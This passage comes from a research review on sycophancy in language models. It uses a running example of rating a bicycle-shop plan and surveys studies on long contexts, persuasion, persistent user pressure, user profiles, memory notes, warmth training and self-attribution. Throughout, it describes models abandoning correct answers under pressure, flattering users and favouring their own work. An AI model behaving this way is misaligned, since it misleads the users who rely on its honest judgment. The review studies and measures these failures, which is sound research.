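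Results for larger models varied by model and task. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 on the multiple-choice questions. These models are now old, and the sizes of the drops are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Performance also declines over many turns, as Sid-Ali notes in summarizing *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. When Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies in those tasks, short and long replacements raised scores about equally, so the length of the text may matter less there than its content.

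These studies measured mistakes on questions with right answers, and such mistakes can shift a rating either way. A model that loses track of the rent might rate the bicycle shop too high, and one that loses track of the partner's salary might rate it too low. Evidence that long inputs make models less accurate therefore doesn't show that long conversations make them more generous.

### Debating, persuading and reading

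Geng and colleagues studied conversation histories with meaningful content. They asked a model for its position on a question, gave it an activity, and then asked again.

There were four activities:

- In a debate, two models from different developers argued opposite sides, each with instructions to convince the other.
- In persuasion, one model worked on another for ten rounds using an assigned technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.
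- In reading, a model read and summarized a political book, essay or speech, up to a limit of 80,000 words.
- In research, a model searched the web for material about one of those works and summarized it.

The main measure was the *stated belief*, a choice between two opposing statements. Geng and colleagues also gave the models situations where they had to act, such as deciding whether to admit a traveler who lacked documents. Another model then inferred a position from the action. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that did.

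| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
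| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

After debates, GPT-5's stated beliefs changed more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models' actions changed about equally often. Claude's beliefs appear firmer partly because it tends to refuse to answer the safety questions.

For persuasion, Geng and colleagues also plotted the changes after 2 to 10 rounds. Stated beliefs moved early and then leveled off, while actions kept changing. A check that uses only ratings could miss the later changes in actions. The assistant might still give the bicycle shop a 5 at turn 40, yet help the user write a resignation letter without mentioning the rent again.

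The reading experiment compared inputs of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from four works. Longer inputs from the two conservative works generally changed more answers. With the two progressive works, answers tended to change early or not at all. The models mostly leaned progressive already, which probably left them less room to move in that direction.

### How many answers would have changed anyway

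All of these figures count differences between one answer and a later one, so they include chance variation. If a model picks one statement with probability $p$ each time, two independent answers differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 18% when $p = 0.9$. Geng and colleagues don't subtract a rate of this kind. In their analysis of the political texts, they test whether the average share of changed answers is greater than zero. A share can't be negative, so purely random changes could pass that test too.

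*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes the missing control. The procedure starts with a transcript that already contains the model's answer, adds a line of pressure from the user, and asks for the answer again. The control condition omits the line of pressure but keeps everything else, including the second request. Subtracting the rate at which answers change in the control from the rate under pressure gives the effect of the pressure.

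There are still good reasons to think that chance doesn't explain all the changes in the reading task. Jiayi Geng, in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), points out that the changes followed the politics of the text, whereas random changes would have no consistent direction. The research task is also a rough control, since it used the same 51 political questions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs there, so chance can hardly account for the 13.5% it changed after reading. (The rates for the individual works average 10.4%, which is still well above 1.7%.) Claude Sonnet 4 changed 10.6% in the research task and 18.4% after reading, so chance could explain more of its changes.

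Neither argument helps with the debates, where models had only two answers to choose from, so any change counted as a move toward the opponent. The way questions were selected probably also raised the rates. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse, along with dilemmas on which models took opposite sides. Models may be less settled on such questions, and some of the disagreements may have arisen by chance, since they were based on a single pair of answers. The 54.7% for GPT-5 is best read as a rate for contested questions when an opponent argues the other side. It would probably be lower for questions picked at random.

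The differences between books suggest that the changes after reading depended more on content than on length. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and 13.7% after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, although both books are long.

In a smaller experiment on six of the texts, Geng and colleagues picked out the sentences most closely related to each of ten political questions. Grok 4's answers changed in 90.0% of cases after it read the full conservative texts, and in 76.7% after it read only the ten most relevant sentences, so most of the effect didn't require 80,000 tokens. Yet redacting the 200 most relevant sentences left the rate at 90.0%. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than any particular piece of information.

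### Pressure that goes on for 25 turns

A long conversation also gives a user more chances to argue. In SPINE, Tang and colleagues had one model play a persistent user who sincerely believes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. At each turn, the simulated user read the latest reply, chose one of 24 tactics, and wrote a one-sentence challenge. A judge model scored each reply from 4 to 0 on how firmly it held the correct position. A score of 0 meant *collapse*, where the model asserted the false claim in its own voice as generally true. The conversation ended at collapse or at turn 25.

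Tang and colleagues used 100 questions with false premises and 100 based on stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in collapse.

| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 21 |
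| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 | 20 |

For each model, the false-premise columns include 2 to 8 questions on which the first reply already lacked the correct answer, so those aren't cases of giving way. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and the judge, which may have affected its own row. A person labeled 100 turns without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 88 of the labels matched.

Because these are running totals, the share of remaining conversations that collapsed between one checkpoint and the next is more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 had 58 false-premise conversations left after turn 5, and 20 of them (34%) collapsed by turn 10. In the next three blocks of five turns, 8 of 38 (21%), 2 of 30 (7%) and 2 of 28 (7%) collapsed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 52% to 38%, 33% and 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 27% to 15% and 11%, then rose to 17%.

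These percentages mostly fall as the transcript grows, though one might expect them to rise if length made the models more likely to give way. The fall doesn't show that length is harmless, because the questions on which a model gives way easily drop out early, leaving those on which it is least likely to do so.

A better comparison holds the number of turns fixed and changes the pressure. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 50% of the false-premise questions when the simulated user adapted to its replies, but on only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. With an adaptive user who had only four strategies, the figure was 33%. The type of argument may matter too. Replies weakened on 44.3% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, against 21.6% of those with plain disagreement. (The simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so emotional appeals may have come at moments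 when the model was already wavering.)

Tang and colleagues did not include an arm of 25 turns without an argument. One could separate length from pressure by presenting the same five challenges back to back in one arm and spread among twenty neutral turns in another. If the model gives way equally often in both, the extra turns had no effect. Another pair of arms could present a single challenge after small talk, at turn 2 in one and turn 25 in the other.

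### What the number of turns predicts

When the content is the same, the number of turns seems to predict fairly little about the verdict. Sid-Ali found about the same shift after 5 turns of one-sided verdicts as after 50, and in Geng and colleagues' persuasion task, most of the change in stated beliefs came early. The turn count is a rough stand-in for other things that could change a rating, since a longer conversation usually contains more arguments, more praise and more earlier verdicts.

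Studies disagree about how unrelated text affects a model's answers. Sid-Ali put fifty trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France, ahead of a yes-or-no code review. The share of "no" answers shifted by 18 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, though the 5-point shift could easily be chance. Fifty balanced verdicts on other pieces of code produced larger shifts of 45 and 30 points respectively, but the code also made the context longer than the trivia did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that long generic text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, whereas Jain and colleagues found that agreement tended to rise with any user context.

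This conflict arises partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Blank space can make a model worse at arithmetic without making it more agreeable. The studies also used different models. Jain and colleagues saw Llama 4 Scout break down in long contexts that it supposedly supported, and a model in that state can give strange answers for reasons unrelated to the user. The "unrelated" text also ranged from blank space to trivia to someone else's chat, and a chat about another subject can still be friendly. These differences probably don't explain the whole conflict, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both measured agreement and found opposite effects.

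For the bicycle shop, this means there is no standard number of points to subtract for forty turns. The experimenter has to run the filler arm on the model that gave the 8, and should look at the spread of the ratings as well as their average. If filler leaves the average at 5.2 but raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to 2.0, length has made the ratings less reliable but not higher. Measuring the average as precisely as before would then take four times as many runs.

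## Measuring the effect of rapport and of knowledge about the user

The filler arm measures how much of the shift comes from length, but the remainder still combines several effects. The bicycle shop conversation is friendly and tells the assistant a good deal about the user. It also puts some pressure on the assistant to agree, because the answer the user hopes to hear is obvious well before turn 40.

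Tone, knowledge and pressure can vary separately. A user can be warm while revealing almost nothing, or push for a high mark in a rude first message. An experimenter can therefore add one ingredient at a time to an otherwise neutral transcript:

| Ingredient | A message that adds it |
|---|---|
| Friendly tone | "Thank you, that was really clear. You've cheered up my lunch break." |
| Knowledge about the user | "I'm 41, I work in insurance accounts, and I don't get on with my manager." |
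| Pressure to agree | "I've set my heart on this shop, so please don't tell me it's a bad idea." |

Researchers have studied knowledge about the user and pressure in some detail. They have paid much less attention to tone on its own.

### A stranger's text and the user's own

The most basic thing a model can know about a user is that the user wrote the text being discussed. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested the effect of this knowledge with 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each post to seven models twice, once with a request to comment on the actions of "the narrator" and once alone, as if the user had written it. A judge model classified each reply by whether it implied that the writer had behaved badly.

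Models that had criticized the narrator often did not criticize the user for the same actions. This happened in 27.7% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest rate, and in 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, the highest. Models rarely criticized the user when they had not criticized the narrator, but they had few chances to do so. Claude had found fault with 94% of the narrators, which left only 12 posts on which it could have become harsher.

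Part of this gap may come from the difference in instructions rather than from sparing anyone's feelings. The prompt about the narrator asked for a judgment, but the post on its own came with no instruction, so a model might have responded to it with sympathy for that reason alone. For the shop plan, it would be better to ask for a rating out of 10 in both arms, and to say "I wrote this" in one and "a stranger wrote this" in the other.

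The same study also varied the user's reported mood. Before sending the post, the researchers told the model about the user's recent mood, either in a system prompt or through a short earlier exchange. Neither condition in this comparison asks for a verdict, so it avoids the earlier difference in instructions. Most models criticized even less often when the mood was included. Gemini 2.5 Flash became 17 to 25 percentage points more sycophantic on these posts. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects, and the models often avoided taking a position instead of openly siding with the user. For example, a shop owner who mentions feeling lonely at work might get plenty of sympathy but no clear opinion of the shop.

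Mood is different from rapport, though. A user can be miserable in the first message, and a long, friendly conversation can be cheerful throughout.

### Advice with and without two weeks of history

Jain and colleagues tested how a user's real conversation history affects a chatbot's advice. For two weeks, 38 participants from American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then took ten quarrels in which Reddit users had decided that the poster was at fault, and rewrote them so that any student might plausibly have sent them. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

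Five models answered these questions under four conditions: with no context, with unrelated machine-generated conversations that were together as long as a participant's history, with the participant's actual history, and with a profile of up to 20 sentences that a model wrote from that history. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context, then the change in percentage points under each of the other conditions. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

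| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Real history | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6* | +2.1* | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9* | +2.8* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3* |

The paper's abstract gives the largest of these changes as "+45%", but the unit is percentage points. Each answer scores 0 or 1, and the regression coefficient for Gemini with a profile is 0.450, so the rate rises from 30% to roughly 75%. A relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to about 44%. (Strictly, that coefficient describes participants who were neither men nor liberals. For the other groups, the estimates run from 37 to 48 points.)

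Neither the real histories nor the profiles changed GPT 5.1's rate significantly, but the synthetic conversations lowered it by 8.8 points. Compared with that control, which matches the real histories in length, the real histories raised the rate by about 14 points, or about 11 in a regression that includes every type of context. The personal history may well have made GPT 5.1 more agreeable while the amount of text made it less so, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The combined regression also finds that profiles raised the rate by 5.8 points, so the finding that they had no significant effect depends partly on the analysis.

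With GPT 4.1 Mini, by contrast, real conversation histories had no more effect than synthetic ones, which contained nothing about the user. In MIT's news article about the study, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain takes this kind of result as a sign that conversation length may sometimes matter more than content.

Knowledge about the user does not fully explain the large effect of profiles, either. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to base its response on the user's personality traits, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the history did. An extra arm with the same profile but no such instruction would help settle the question. Participants also rated how accurately two of the models had described their personalities, and higher ratings did not go with more agreement.

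Knowledge did matter in another part of the study, where the models explained political issues and participants rated how closely each explanation matched their views. Having a history in context made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a participant's politics very accurately, the participant rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views, on a four-point scale, than when it could not infer those views at all. Similarly, an assistant that knows how much a shop owner dislikes the manager could present the plan as an escape and the rent as a minor detail, without flattering anyone.

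Nobody scored these histories for friendliness, and participants asked about statistics, recipes, job applications and many other topics. The study therefore measures the effect of having a history with a user, regardless of rapport.

### Counting only unwarranted agreement

Jain and colleagues could treat agreement as a fault because they chose disputes in which most people agreed the user was wrong. In most conversations the user is sometimes right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues judge the user's claim before they judge the reply. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages, each designed to lead a model to agree with a particular invented user. The messages cover facts, morals, the user's opinion of themselves, the user's own work, and the nature of AI.

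The grader, a language model, starts with a label that classifies the claim as, for example, valid, refuted or disputed among experts. It then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags the reply only if the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. For example, the grader should not flag a model for agreeing with the shop's owner that bicycles sell better in spring than in winter, but it should flag the reply if the owner says that a shop doesn't need insurance and the model calls this a sensible saving. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples, and expert labels on 93% of another 99.

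Each of the 14 models answered the messages when given a one-paragraph profile, a 32,000-token conversation, both, or neither. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with no added context.

| What came before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
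| The user's profile, then science, math and programming questions | +2.42 |
| A conversation with an invented user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A different user's profile | little change |
| Science, math and programming questions alone | −1.45 |

The user's own profile raised the rate for all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The rate depends far more on which model someone uses than on whether it has a profile, since the models' rates without any added context ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

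Giving the model a different user's profile had almost no effect, which suggests that the information has to fit the person asking. But conversations with other invented users raised inappropriate agreement by roughly 3 to 4 points compared with technical questions of the same length, even though the model cannot have learned anything about the current user from them. Tone could explain some of this increase, but the conversations also contain opinions, personal circumstances and an assistant's replies, and the study does not separate their effects.

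The profile's effect shrinks when other text comes between it and the message. In the two-by-two design, the effect fell from 6.97 points to 1.82 after a conversation with the same user. After the technical questions, the profile adds 3.87 points (from −1.45 to +2.42). Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that distance may weaken the profile's influence and that the conversation may already convey much of what the profile contains.

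Both explanations fit the numbers. Technical questions reveal nothing about the user, so repetition can't account for the fall from 6.97 to 3.87. Distance is the more likely reason, although the dry style of the technical text might also have encouraged more critical answers. The amount of text in between stays the same for the fall from 3.87 to 1.82, so the overlap between the profile and the conversation better explains that fall.

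In the bicycle shop case, if the service inserts a profile at the start of every chat, the profile is right next to the plan in the new chat and forty turns away from it in the old one. The profile could therefore have more influence in the new chat. The size of the problem in ordinary use is uncertain, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users and messages they wrote to provoke agreement.

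### Short notes from earlier chats

Some products carry information between chats by extracting short notes from old conversations and adding the relevant ones to new conversations. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three of these memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, on the MIST benchmark. It has 398 questions about science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas, all with an accepted answer. For each item, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception that leads to a wrong answer. The model under test then answered the question with no history, with the whole conversation in context, or with the notes alone.

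Let $C$ be the set of questions that the model answers correctly without history. For each question $q$ in $C$, let $a_q$ be the model's answer in the condition under test, and $w_q$ the wrong answer that the user's misconception favors. The main measure that Bensal and colleagues use, *strict sycophancy*, is then

$$\text{strict sycophancy} = \frac{\left|\{q \in C : a_q = w_q\}\right|}{|C|}$$

where the vertical bars stand for the number of questions in a set. The denominator leaves out questions that the model got wrong from the start, since a user can't talk it out of an answer it never gave. The numerator leaves out switches to any wrong answer other than the user's. If a model answers 190 questions correctly without history and then gives the user's wrong answer to 38 of them, it scores 20%.

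GPT-5.2 had these rates of strict sycophancy:

| What the model had in context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The rates without history are presumably above zero because the model's answers vary from one run to the next, so that row gives a rough estimate of how much is due to chance. Other models showed the same jump on the moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with notes from Mem0.

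Length can't be the cause here, because Mem0's notes for the moral dilemmas averaged only 47 tokens. A sentence or two about the user's beliefs had a much larger effect than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues attribute this to the extraction step, which tends to keep what the user believes and drop the assistant's objections. When they replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary of what both speakers had said, the rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. For conversations in which the user admitted the mistake, it fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

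The rate also depends on how the software introduces the material. On the moral dilemmas, it was 12.6% when the model received the full conversation with a minimal prompt, and 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as stored memories.

In conversations where the user held the right view, the notes also led models to correct 72% to 87% of the moral answers they had first got wrong. The models seem to give the user's opinion a great deal of weight whether or not it is right.

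Suppose the assistant said at turn 18 that the shop's rent looked too high, and the user replied that it was fine. A note reading "User considers the rent affordable" would carry the user's opinion into the next chat, but not the assistant's objection. MIST measures switches between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many points such a note would add to a rating. It does show that the amount of stored text poorly predicts its influence.

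### Pressure to agree

Users put mild pressure on a model when they hope for a good mark, and more when they argue with a bad one. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of them overall, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when the user didn't.

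Pushback may have caused some of that difference, but the figures can't show how much. People pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere), and that topic had a high rate of sycophancy to begin with. The classifier also considered whether Claude kept its position when challenged, so conversations with pushback gave Claude more opportunities to be rated sycophantic.

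Anthropic used its findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models at the time. Researchers identified common ways users push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations about relationships around them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

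To test the result, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and the rate fell in other areas too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement, since much else changes between models. The choice of conversations may also have helped the newer models. Earlier versions had failed in all of them, perhaps sometimes by chance, so a new attempt would be expected to go somewhat better.

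Some SycoDrift messages put subtle pressure on the model by signaling that the user does not want to hear disagreement, while others invite it. With no added context, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages least open to disagreement and 14.0% of the most open ones. This 20-point gap is nearly three times the effect of the profile. The evidence is weaker than for the profile, though, because the open and closed messages differ in wording and content, while the profile experiment used identical messages in every condition.

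In the shop example, this is a reason to look closely at the last message before the rating. A user who writes "Be honest, I can take it" is as friendly as one who writes "Please tell me I'm not crazy", but is asking for a different answer. If the long chat contains one of these sentences and the new chat contains neither, the experimenter could mistake that sentence's effect for the effect of forty friendly turns.

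### Warmth from training

Developers can also train a model to be warm before it talks to any user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on 3,667 replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. On questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief with the question. This paper is the published version of the 2025 study whose rewriting method could also produce warm and neutral histories for the shop plan.

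The extra training alone does not seem to be responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold versions ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

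Some of the test questions came with a sentence that expressed a feeling or a relationship with the model. Sadness widened the gap in error rate between the warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Deference or admiration toward the model narrowed it to 5.2, and expressions of closeness made no significant difference. This last result doesn't show that closeness is harmless, because closeness could raise both models' errors by the same amount without changing the gap. Each cue was also a single sentence in a single message, so the results don't measure the effect of rapport built over a long conversation.

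Rapport exists only in the transcript, but trained warmth is in the model's weights and so is present in every chat, including a new one. The verdict shift can therefore miss trained warmth altogether. Suppose warmth training added 1.5 points to every rating the model gives. The shop plan's averages of 7.8 and 5.6 would become 9.3 and 7.1, and the shift would still be 2.2. Likewise, a model that gave the plan a 9 in both chats would have a shift of zero, even if 9 was far too generous.

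A system prompt instruction to be warm falls between training a model to be warm and building rapport with it, because the instruction is part of the context but does not build up over a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such instructions on three models. Accuracy fell in some cases, but by less than with training and less consistently.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training for warmth may make a model more agreeable because warmth in human writing often goes with avoiding contradiction, and because people who rate model replies may reward warmth over correctness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only limited support for the second explanation. In three large datasets of human preferences, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The two replies were most often equally agreeable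 in each dataset, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

Automated graders may also contribute to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They then trained a small Llama model using graders that either emphasized or played down each of 20 values. On average, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the grader emphasized the value and 36.9% when the grader played it down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

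### Friendly tone on its own

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only the warmth of a long conversation and then measures the model's verdict on a fixed proposal, though several come close.

MIST includes conversations with a supportive assistant and others with a critical one. With the whole conversation in context, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was 15.5% after the supportive assistant and 5.3% after the critical one. But the supportive assistant goes along with the user's misconception and the critical one disputes it, so the conversations differ in opinion as well as tone.

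In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) gave five models prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish after a polite history, an impolite one or a neutral baseline, and collected 22,500 responses. Polite prompts improved the average quality of responses by up to 11%, though the best tone depended on the language and the model. The quality scores cover traits such as clarity, depth and readability, which can all improve while the bicycle shop's rating stays at 5.

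Rapport could raise a model's ratings if friendly messages activate its internal representations of positive emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and linked those for positive emotions, such as happiness, love and calm, to sycophancy. Suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The effect of rapport would need its own test, because the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly rather than giving it a friendly transcript to read.

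So the 1.5-point increase that warmth gave the shop plan's rating in the worked example is still invented. Existing studies don't show whether a real effect would be larger, smaller or zero. The findings on mood and on conversations with invented users make some effect plausible, at least for some models, but they come from yes-or-no judgments about behavior and claims and can't be reliably converted into points out of 10.

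The warm and neutral arms without new facts would provide the missing measurement, but they are harder to write than they look because an assistant that replies warmly tends to approve of things. "What a lovely way to put it" is mild praise, and "I love where this is going" is close to a verdict on the plan. One solution is to run two warm arms. In one, only the user is friendly, and the assistant's replies are the same as in the neutral arm. In the other, both are friendly. If the rating rises only when the assistant's replies are warm too, the cause is probably the assistant's own words and not the user's friendliness.

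## Measuring the pull of the model's own earlier statements

At turn 22 the assistant called the bicycle shop plan "really well thought through". When it gives the plan an 8 at turn 40, it may be agreeing with the user, who obviously likes the plan, or with its own earlier remark. Agreeing with the user is sycophancy if the plan doesn't deserve the 8. The *consistency effect* is the influence of a model's earlier statements and judgments on its later ones.

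Sycophancy can also cause a consistency effect. The assistant may have praised the plan at turn 22 only because the user sounded excited. Even if the user has grown doubtful by turn 40, the praise is still in the transcript and looks like an assessment.

To test for a consistency effect, the experimenter keeps the user's opinion out of the conversation and varies only what the assistant said. The user asks about the plan in a neutral tone, and the assistant's comment on it is favorable in one arm and unfavorable in the other. Another pair of arms contains the same two comments, but in a review by someone else that the user pastes in. If $\bar y$ is the average final rating, the part of the effect that depends on the comment being the assistant's own is

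$$C = (\bar y_{\text{own},+} - \bar y_{\text{own},-}) - (\bar y_{\text{other},+} - \bar y_{\text{other},-})$$

Suppose the ratings average 7.0 and 5.2 after the assistant's own comments, and 6.6 and 5.6 after the pasted ones. Then $C$ is (7.0 − 5.2) − (6.6 − 5.6), or 0.8 points. The other 1.0 point of the 1.8-point gap comes from having an opinion of the plan in the context, whoever it is attributed to.

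The pasted review is a necessary control because an earlier verdict can act as an *anchor*, a number that draws later estimates toward it even when it carries no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic et al., 2026) studied this in models that grade text. Some judges received no notes about earlier attempts, some were told that the text was a revision, and some were also given the attempt number and the previous score. Across 185,271 evaluations, ratings moved toward the previous score, with a clear effect in seven of eight models.

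### Earlier verdicts on other things

A model's past verdicts on other items could also affect its judgment of a new one. Sid-Ali's AMEL study, discussed earlier for its results on length and position, tests this. The prompts contain no user opinion for the model to agree with. The model answers a yes-or-no question about a piece of code ("Is this code production-ready?"), a forum comment or a meal. Before that, it sees 5, 10, 20 or 50 similar questions with answers in the assistant's role. These answers are 90% "no" in one condition, 90% "yes" in another, and evenly split in a third.

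An update in June 2026 added a twelfth model, bringing the study to 84,088 answers and 8,387 bias scores. Each score compares ten answers after a history with ten in a fresh context. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of these comparisons. Chance probably explains only a small part of these changes, because in about 88% of the comparisons Sid-Ali could classify by certainty, the model had given the same answer every time in a fresh context.

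The effect was larger where the model was unsure. The average bias score was −0.135 for items where its fresh answers were most divided and −0.041 for items where they were unanimous. The bicycle shop plan is a middling proposal, so it probably belongs with the divided items.

Mostly negative histories changed verdicts more than mostly positive ones. Ignoring direction, the average change was 0.169 after the negative histories and 0.111 after the positive ones, a ratio of 1.52. (It was 1.62 before the update.)

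The study found that 5 turns shift verdicts about as much as 50, but it tested no histories shorter than five turns, so the effect might already be complete after one. In a follow-up that measured the probability of "yes" directly, that probability continued to shift for Llama 3.2 3B between 5 and 50 turns, by 0.04 after mostly negative histories and 0.13 after mostly positive ones.

### Which way the verdicts moved

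The study's main conclusion is that a history of "no" makes the next "no" more likely. Its own formula seems to contradict this. The bias score is

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{fresh context})$$

where $r^*$ is "yes" after a mostly positive history and "no" after a mostly negative or balanced one. A negative score after a mostly negative history therefore means that "no" became *less* common. But the text treats negative scores as shifts toward "no" after every kind of history.

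| Earlier verdicts | Average bias score | Shift according to the formula | Shift according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | 11.3 points toward "yes" | 11.3 points toward "no" |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | 10.1 points toward "yes" | 10.1 points toward "no" |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | 5.3 points toward "yes" | 5.3 points toward "yes" |

The detailed results support the formula. Sid-Ali lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times in a fresh context and accepted all ten times after a mostly negative history. Each scores −1.00, so a negative score there means a shift toward "yes".

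The code reviews support the same conclusion. In a fresh context, the average probability of "yes" was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and every type of history in that follow-up raised it. On the same code, the average scores after fifty balanced verdicts were −0.30 and −0.45. A probability of about 0.13 cannot fall by 0.30, so these scores can hardly be shifts toward "no".

These checks cover only two small models. If the formula also holds for the other ten, verdicts were about 6 points *less* favorable after a run of approvals than after rejections, the opposite of a consistency effect. If the paper's text is right, they were 16.6 points more favorable. Under the formula, the overall average of −0.054 would have no clear meaning because it mixes changes in "yes" with changes in "no", though the paper presents it as a five-point move toward "no".

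A shift in the opposite direction would not be very surprising. The verdicts in the histories were accurate, so a mostly negative history contained mostly bad code, and mediocre code may look good after nine terrible pieces. A better test would show the same earlier items in every arm and change only the verdicts.

So AMEL shows that a run of earlier judgments can change the next one, especially when the model is unsure, but it does not show that models stick to the verdicts they have been giving. Its histories were also written in advance. When Sid-Ali had three models judge 21 items in a row, so that the history consisted of their own answers, they said "no" more and more often. But the bad items came last, and the models would have rejected those in a fresh context too.

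### Judging an action the model has just taken

The evidence is stronger when a model judges its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches, the actions of computer-using agents and other outputs. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action or output more favorably when the transcript shows it as the model's own.

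In the baseline condition, the user's message contains the patch and starts a new context. In the "previous turn" condition, the same patch appears as the assistant's last message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model writes a patch and rates it in a single reply.

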